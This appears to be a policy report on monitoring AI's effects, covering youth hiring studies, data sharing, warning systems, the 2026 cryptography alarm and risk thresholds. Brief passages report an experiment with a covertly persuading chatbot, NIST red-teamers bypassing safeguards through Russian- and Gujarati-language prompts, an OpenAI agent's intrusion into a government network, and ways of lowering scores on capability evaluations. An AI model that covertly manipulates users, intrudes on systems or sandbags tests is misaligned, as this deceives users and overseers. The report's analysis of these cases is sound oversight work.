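| More exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
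| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated their main figure, a 19% gap, from the first column. If employment starts at 100 in both groups, it ends at 89 in the more exposed jobs and 110 in the less exposed ones, and 89 is 19% less than 110. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of mass job losses.

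Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% gap does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Some who could not find work as programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead, which would widen the gap by shrinking one group and enlarging the other. If five people moved from one group of 100 to another group of 100, the groups would have 95 and 105 people, a gap of almost 10%, although everybody still had a job.

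Earlier versions of the American paper reported a gap of 13%, then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer a simpler measure, on which the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points. Comparing the first headline figure with the latest would wrongly suggest a rise of six points.

The fall in permanent hiring in France amounts to about 75,000 contracts over a year, according to ChannelNews. Firms did not simply switch to temporary contracts. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring on all types of contract fell by 22.1% in the most exposed jobs but rose by 1% in the least exposed. The difference in permanent hiring shrank with age, from 20.8 points among people in their twenties to 3.8 points among the over-fifties.

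The pattern was reversed in Canada, where youth hiring fell by about 18% in jobs with little exposure to AI and by about 6% in jobs that AI might replace. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed out that when hiring falls across the whole economy, it is hard to attribute the fall in particular jobs to AI.

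### How the choices change the answer

The French and American gaps look similar, but the French one is in hiring and the American one is in the number of people employed. Calculated the same way as the American figure, French hiring in the most exposed jobs is about 22% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. If a firm with 100 young employees normally replaces 30 of them a year, a 22% cut in hiring leaves it with about 93 after one year. The American shortfall in employment is therefore a much larger change.

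A fall in hiring may not reduce employment if fewer people leave their jobs. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that departures from permanent jobs among French people in their twenties fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Young employees may be staying because other firms are hiring less, or firms may be hiring less because fewer jobs open up.

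The French researchers also compared nearly 600 firms that reported intensive use of AI with other firms. Hiring of young people had developed less favourably at the heavy users, but their total employment had not fallen significantly by comparison. The result for total employment is weak reassurance about the young, because a comparison based on 600 firms could easily miss a shortfall in one small age group. In the American sample, 22–25-year-olds are less than 10% of employees, so a 19% shortfall among them would reduce a typical firm's workforce by less than 2%.

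The survey measured AI use only at the start of 2026, long after the differences in hiring had appeared. A firm that stopped recruiting in 2023 for other reasons and adopted AI in 2025 would count as a heavy user whose hiring had fallen. Alliancy reports that the researchers consider this a major limitation and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

**Age.** The Canadian group includes teenagers, many of whom look for different jobs from graduates. *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada’s Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026), from the Canadian research centre CSLS, reports that the recent weakness is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. If graduates in office jobs made up a fifth of all young people hired and their hiring fell by 20%, total youth hiring would fall by only 4%. A slump in teenage jobs could completely hide that drop.

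*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) describes a method for classifying jobs by their exposure to AI, which the later Canadian study appears to share. The method starts with expert assessments of which human abilities AI can imitate, then considers the nature of each job to judge whether AI would support the worker or take over. The jobs that AI might replace include software engineers and accountants, but also retail salespeople, while cashiers and bartenders count as low exposure. A downturn in shops and restaurants would therefore affect both categories and blur the comparison between them.

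The French economists used agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to rate 16,740 job skills from 0 to 5 by how well the AI of April 2026 could perform each one alone, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*. They then lowered the scores for work that needs experience or human contact. Accounting clerks scored 99 out of 100 and childminders 1. The index reflects AI in 2026, but the fall in hiring began when the models could do much less.

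Firms recruited heavily after the pandemic, so a comparison that starts in 2022 may reflect the end of a hiring boom. Canadian hiring in jobs that involve a lot of programming fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Mehdi thinks firms may have overhired then and adjusted later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that, in their data, the position of exposed young workers had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and then fell below it.

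Analysts at the Bank of Canada used the same labour force survey as Statistics Canada and reached a more worrying result. They compared 2025 with 2015–2019, used a different index of AI exposure, and measured how often unemployed people found work. In the earlier period, people from fully exposed occupations were 2.2 percentage points less likely to find a job than people from occupations with no exposure. By 2025 the difference was 13.9 points. Nobody works in an occupation at either extreme, so these figures are upper limits, and the analysts call them early signals that don't show that AI alone is responsible. An official who read only one of the two Canadian studies would think the question more settled than it is.

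The American result shrinks when researchers allow for education. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment grew 17.9 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to 9.1 points and was only marginally significant. In a larger set of firms with a shorter history, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which was not statistically significant.

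If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. The data do not show which explanation is right.

The effect of AI on junior hiring is also hard to separate from the effect of remote work. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries and found that the AI effect largely disappeared once they separated it from the effect of working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the payroll data, and most of the gap remained, at 15.2 points. The French researchers suggest that the two causes may be linked, because firms with remote staff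 had to write down their procedures, which made the work easier to automate.

The payroll records over-represent large firms and occupations with high AI exposure, and the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Household surveys represent the country better but contain too few young people in exposed jobs for precise estimates.

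Despite these differences, researchers in all three countries found that employers adjusted through hiring rather than dismissals. CSLS attributes 89.3% of the rise in Canadian unemployment since early 2023 to greater difficulty in finding work. A government that relied on layoff notices would therefore miss most of the change, whatever its cause, and would do better to track first jobs by age and occupation. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, plans to update its main results every month. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

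### What an experiment can show about persuasion

Governments cannot randomly assign graduates to a labour market without AI, but researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla did so with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). One chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

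Ordinary monitoring would almost certainly have missed the covert effect. Users had no reason to complain because they did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it could not reliably detect a shift of 1 point. A much larger poll might detect the shift but would not show whether the chatbot, an election campaign or a rise in prices had caused it. Random assignment solves this problem because campaigns and prices affect every group in the experiment alike.

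Covert manipulation had far less effect than open argument in this experiment, although it sounds more sinister. Regulators can use this result, with some caution, to decide what to examine first. The covert chatbot argued only when the subject arose, so its users may have heard much less argument than people in the open conversation. The experiment also covered only one policy over eight weeks, and a company determined to influence its users could steer conversations towards the topic.

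Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. If 50 million people used a slanted chatbot and the result held for them, the shift would equal 500,000 people changing their minds, enough to decide a close referendum.

An experiment cannot show whether any company is doing this. To find out, officials would need to ask commercial chatbots the same political questions regularly and look for a consistent slant. They would also need to know how many people discuss politics with each chatbot, a number that only the company has.

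### The data that companies hold

Governments could require companies to share such numbers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein et al., 2024) argues for connecting three kinds of information: how companies build a model into products and how much those products use it; how people use the products; and what incidents and wider effects follow.

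Junior accounting jobs show why the connection matters. An AI developer can measure how heavily a bookkeeping program relies on its model. The program's maker knows which clients have stopped entering invoices by hand, and the state knows how many clerks those clients hired. None of these facts alone reveals much about jobs, but combining them would let an analyst compare hiring before and after each firm adopted the software. The French researchers could not do this because they had measured AI use only once. The comparison would still be imperfect because firms choose when to adopt, and one already in trouble may buy the software to save on wages.

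Since 2024, governments have obtained little data on chatbot use. The new laws in Europe and California mostly produce incident reports and risk assessments, which don't show how many people use a chatbot or for what. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because the Commission can consider a model's number of registered users when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. But these decisions cover one model at a time and don't produce regular statistics.

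Official surveys of firms fill part of the gap. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. The bank asked some 7,000 firms that already take part in its monthly business survey, which is a cheap way to measure exposure.

The share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6% to 12% in a year, according to Mehdi and Frenette. About 6% of those businesses, or fewer than one in a hundred of all businesses, said they had cut jobs because of AI. These answers probably understate the effect on young people, because a manager who leaves a junior post unfilled may not count that as cutting a job.

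Companies also publish some usage data voluntarily, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent and the Anthropic Economic Index. The index reports which work tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand over the task or use Claude to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to show that young people's employment had fallen mainly in occupations where users hand tasks over. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the extent to which users hand tasks over. Where people mostly used Claude as an assistant, employment was flat or rising. Simple explanations based on interest rates or remote work would not predict this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI plays a part in the decline.

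The index also covers only Anthropic's customers, and Claude itself classifies their conversations. The March 2025 release included only the consumer app, while later ones added businesses that connect to the model through their own software, so a change between releases could reflect a change in who was counted. Anthropic publishes the index voluntarily and could stop at any time.

Officials can also measure some uses without asking any company. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute examined about 177,000 tools that developers had published in open collections. These tools let AI agents do things such as search a database or send an email. The institute sorted them by the kind of task and by whether they only read information or also change something outside the model. Tools that make such changes grew from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months, and about two-thirds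 of all the tools were for software development. A regulator could watch the same collections for new tools that move money.

The method gives an early view of what agents can do and roughly how popular each ability is. It leaves out companies' private in-house tools, which may include the most consequential ones. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, since one copy may run thousands of times and another never. Still, they are a better measure than the GitHub stars that researchers used for deepfakes, because people generally download a tool to run it.

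Companies and civil liberties groups have good reasons to be wary of giving governments more data on chatbot use. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political views. A government that could read those conversations could also use them against its critics, and people who feared this might stop asking for help. Even aggregate counts can identify someone if they cover a rare condition in a small town.

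The commercial objection is that figures on users and tasks reveal which products are succeeding, and competitors or investors would pay for them.

Most of these objections apply to conversations and detailed records, not to national totals. A company could sort conversations on its own servers and send only quarterly counts, such as the number of users who discuss politics, leaving out small groups. A statistics agency would be a better recipient than a regulator or the police, because such agencies already hold confidential business returns and the law can bar them from passing these on. Large companies could report first, to spare start-ups the cost. Officials would depend on each company's own sorting, so independent auditors would need to check a sample of conversations under strict confidentiality.

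Arrangements with companies would not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Surveys are the only realistic way to measure how people use these models.

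## How warnings lead to action, or fail to

A quarterly count of worrying chatbot conversations would protect people only if it reached an official who could check it and had the power to respond. Warnings about AI risks have failed at each of these steps.

### Where warnings stop

Some warnings go to the wrong place. OpenAI reported its agent's intrusion to Services Australia by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs, and the Prime Minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

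Other warnings reach several offices that each hold only part of the evidence. Suppose the same general-purpose model makes serious errors in a recruitment tool, a medical device and a search engine. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the reports could go to a national product regulator, a medical device authority and the AI Office. Each would at first know of only one incident, and someone would have to compare all three to notice the common cause.

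Evaluators often understand a warning but have no legal power to act on it. AISI showed that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened network, but both were already on the market when it published the result, and it could not have ordered OpenAI to hold them back. The British government has not published its AI Risk Register, so MPs don't know what it requires of each department and cannot ask whether the department has done it.

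A warning can also stay inside the agency that produced it. In October 2024, NIST ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia in which about 40 researchers tried to break AI systems. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Meta's Llama model, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. Companies that sent representatives to the exercise could fix their own products, but developers of similar systems did not get the findings.

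American officials have since gained real influence over which models reach the public, although outsiders can see little of how they use it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government early access to new models. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, summarising a CNBC report, says the government then blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored access after weeks of negotiation. A White House official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when to release their models. However, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime".

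The rules for these reviews are classified. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) reports, citing Axios's sources, that the reviews cover only closed models and restrict even the developer's own staff from using a new model for 30 days. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered the question of which models the framework covers. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials have blocked a safe model or approved a dangerous one. Exempting open models also leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

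### The cryptography warning

One warning in 2026, about cryptography, did reach people who could check it and act on it. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, messages and passwords secret, and much of it relies on problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. RSA, a common method, is safe only while nobody can work out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to give a particular number.

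Future quantum computers could solve some of these problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different ones. In June 2026, Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The most important systems had earlier deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures.

The first public sign that AI might upset this timetable came on 28 July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

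VandeHei reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, about faster progress than they had expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in everyday use, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The table shows how the warning became public. Most of the dates come from a timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

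| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From the summer | Companies report their progress privately to the US government |
| Some weeks before 3 December | The NSA reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research |
| 25–29 November | Rumours spread that AI has broken a major encryption method |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards; outside cryptographers see no short-term danger |
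| 2 December | The NSA and two other US agencies warn that AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports the request to pause; Google and Mozilla announce a move away from a common encryption method |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish a joint statement |

The government's warning concerned different findings from those in the rumours and published papers. More than 20 cryptographers reviewed the papers and concluded that the new attack was slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) criticises the "breathless commentary" that preceded this review. Some people concluded that the whole affair was a false alarm, but two days later the government announced that there were other, unpublished weaknesses.

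Outsiders could check the first set of findings but not the second. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. A claim that an attack is somewhat faster than before is harder to judge, because even if a computer checks the proof, human experts may still need to confirm that it addresses the right question.

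The public has to rely on governments to assess the unpublished weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The American agencies also saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA has mixed interests because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that few people know about. But it urged a faster switch, which is some evidence that it did not put that benefit first.

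The warning led to action because the people who received it could understand it and a remedy already existed. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff for this work. It could tell the operators of the most sensitive government networks to hurry, and NIST had already published replacement standards. The companies also had a reason to act because their own systems were at risk. In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said they would finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. No AI incident law would clearly have required them to report the weaknesses, because nobody had been harmed and the models were doing what researchers had asked.

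Even so, months passed between the first private reports and the public warning. The companies are not publishing exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. Waiting had a downside, because adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. But an earlier announcement might have revealed to them which mathematics to study.

### The request to pause

*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by 4 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

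The companies' statement of 5 December did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that they opposed a general halt, but either company may still have paused some of its work. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

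The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. People come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and Goldwasser doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

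Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. That is a stronger reason to protect the results and limit who can see them, as the companies say they have done, than to stop the work, unless the companies cannot keep the results secret. Outsiders have little evidence about whether they can, because the companies largely check their own security.

### Two dilemmas about timing

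The agencies acted before anyone had used the weaknesses to cause harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge pointed out that an early British royal commission on motor cars worried most about dust from unsurfaced roads. Planners had already built cities around the car when the larger problems became obvious.

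The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI gains new abilities faster than evidence about its risks appears. Governments can ease this dilemma by gathering evidence faster, but that helps less with Collingridge's dilemma if the technology is already hard to change. Encryption is an extreme case, since replacing it takes years even when everyone agrees it should be replaced.

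The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the best chance to prevent misuse ends on the day of release, before anyone has seen how people will use the model.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. Delaying a release by 30 days costs money, but officials can end the delay at any time. If they let a company publish a model's weights, they cannot undo that decision, so it deserves more caution even when the evidence is equally weak.

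### Waiting for harm, or acting on plausible harm

Governments that wait for demonstrated harm can write rules for problems that exist. They also avoid restricting useful products because of a mistaken forecast. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay on the AI as Normal Technology website, comes close to this position. It describes three features that make an intervention "extraordinary":

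- It responds to anticipated harm instead of harm that has occurred.
- It restricts companies that make tools, not the people who misuse them.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs. By this standard the classified American reviews need a lot, since they have the first two and arguably the third.

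If governments wait for proof of a severe risk, the first proof may be a disaster. Economic effects usually develop slowly because firms have to reorganise around a new tool. The essay acknowledges that attackers don't have to reorganise, so misuse can follow a new ability much sooner. RAND (2026) adds that the wait-and-see approach has done nothing to prepare society for shocks.

The American journalist Derek Thompson, whose views the essay disputes, supports acting earlier. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His argument is strongest for severe and irreversible harms. A government that delays a safe model loses some months of benefits, but if it allows a model that helps start an epidemic, it cannot reverse the deaths.

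The main objection to restrictions is that they might achieve little and keep expanding. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, and the essay estimates that models available to everyone trail the best ones by at most a few months. To keep an ability from criminals for longer, governments would have to restrict open models, license releases and perhaps control what researchers can publish. The essay argues that supporters of early action should say in advance where they would stop.

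A delay of a few months can still be valuable. If a software company needs six weeks to fix a flaw, a three-month delay gives it enough time, but the delay only postpones the harm if nobody uses it to fix anything.

### Measures triggered by thresholds

Governments and companies can also agree in advance on a threshold, a measurable result that will trigger a specific response. For instance, if a model can break into a hardened network unaided, its developer might have to limit that ability to approved users until defenders have prepared. Agreeing before anyone knows which product will be affected lets companies know what to expect and makes it harder to argue about whether the evidence is good enough once money is at stake.

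OpenAI used such a threshold on 1 September 2026, when it announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber security, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned a broad release but would initially offer the strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers. The threshold led to a restriction, but OpenAI had written the definition, judged the model and chosen the response while preparing to sell shares to the public. AISI's results supported the rating three months after the announcement.

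An invented example shows why it matters who sets the threshold. Suppose ten of every 100 new models would cause serious harm without extra safeguards. No test identifies them perfectly, so regulators must choose between a low threshold, which flags many models, and a high one, which flags few. Each false alarm delays a safe model and costs its developer $50 million. Each missed model costs society $1 billion more than one caught in time.

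| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Safe models delayed | 27 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Cost of false alarms | $1.35 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Cost of missed models | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Total | $2.35 billion | $4.45 billion |

The low threshold is much cheaper overall. It catches three more dangerous models but raises 18 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing whenever a miss costs more than $300 million. However, three-quarters of its alarms are false, which might lead officials and companies to start ignoring them.

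If a developer paid for every false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from missed models, the low threshold would cost it $1.45 billion and the high one $0.85 billion. A purely self-interested company would therefore choose the high threshold, which is worse for everyone else. This is a good reason to involve someone outside the company, even though the company knows its models best.

The choice of threshold also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 100 were dangerous and the test were equally accurate, the low threshold would be worth choosing only if a miss cost more than about $3.3 billion. Nobody knows this proportion for an emerging risk, but regulators can state the figure they assume and revise it as they learn more.

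A threshold can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. A developer could stop just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, for example, and improve the model in ways that don't count as training, such as giving it more time to work on each task. A developer could also lower a model's score on a capability evaluation, without necessarily making it less dangerous, by limiting its computing power during the test or training it to refuse questions that resemble the test.

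Regulators can make this harder by using several measures, changing the tests, and having independent testers run them with safeguards switched off. They can also keep some tests secret, but that would make the rules less predictable for companies and prevent outsiders from checking the results.

The threshold must also trigger action early enough. If hospitals need nine months to strengthen their networks, and open models match the best closed ones on cyber tasks within six months, an alarm raised when a closed model first completes the attack would come three months too late. Regulators would have to react to an earlier sign, such as a model completing half of the attack. More models would reach that point without ever becoming dangerous, so false alarms would increase.

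### Building resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan propose putting more effort into resilience, which RAND defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely mainly on well-behaved models or on keeping powerful ones away from criminals. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. Their position grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

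The best argument for resilience is that it can help even when the forecast is wrong. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's papers recommended systems in which operators can quickly replace one encryption method with another. This would help whether the next weakness came from an AI model, a quantum computer or a human mathematician. Resilience doesn't remove the need for monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly for early warning of AI that speeds up its own development.

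Resilience is easy to support because people define it differently. ITPro consulted more than 50 experts for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and they did not fully agree on a definition. Backup specialists took it to mean restoring damaged systems, while governance teams took it to mean having proof for regulators. A minister could relabel existing spending as resilience without making anybody safer. General preparation also offers limited protection against harms from which a society cannot recover, such as permanently losing control of AI.

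Resilience requires action from thousands of hospitals, water companies and local councils, many of them short of money. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* suggests that governments find it easier to justify restrictions on a few AI companies than to change the rest of society. Deadlines for named organisations can help, and the American order on post-quantum encryption set some. But its first deadline, in 2030, now looks late because Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption about three years earlier.
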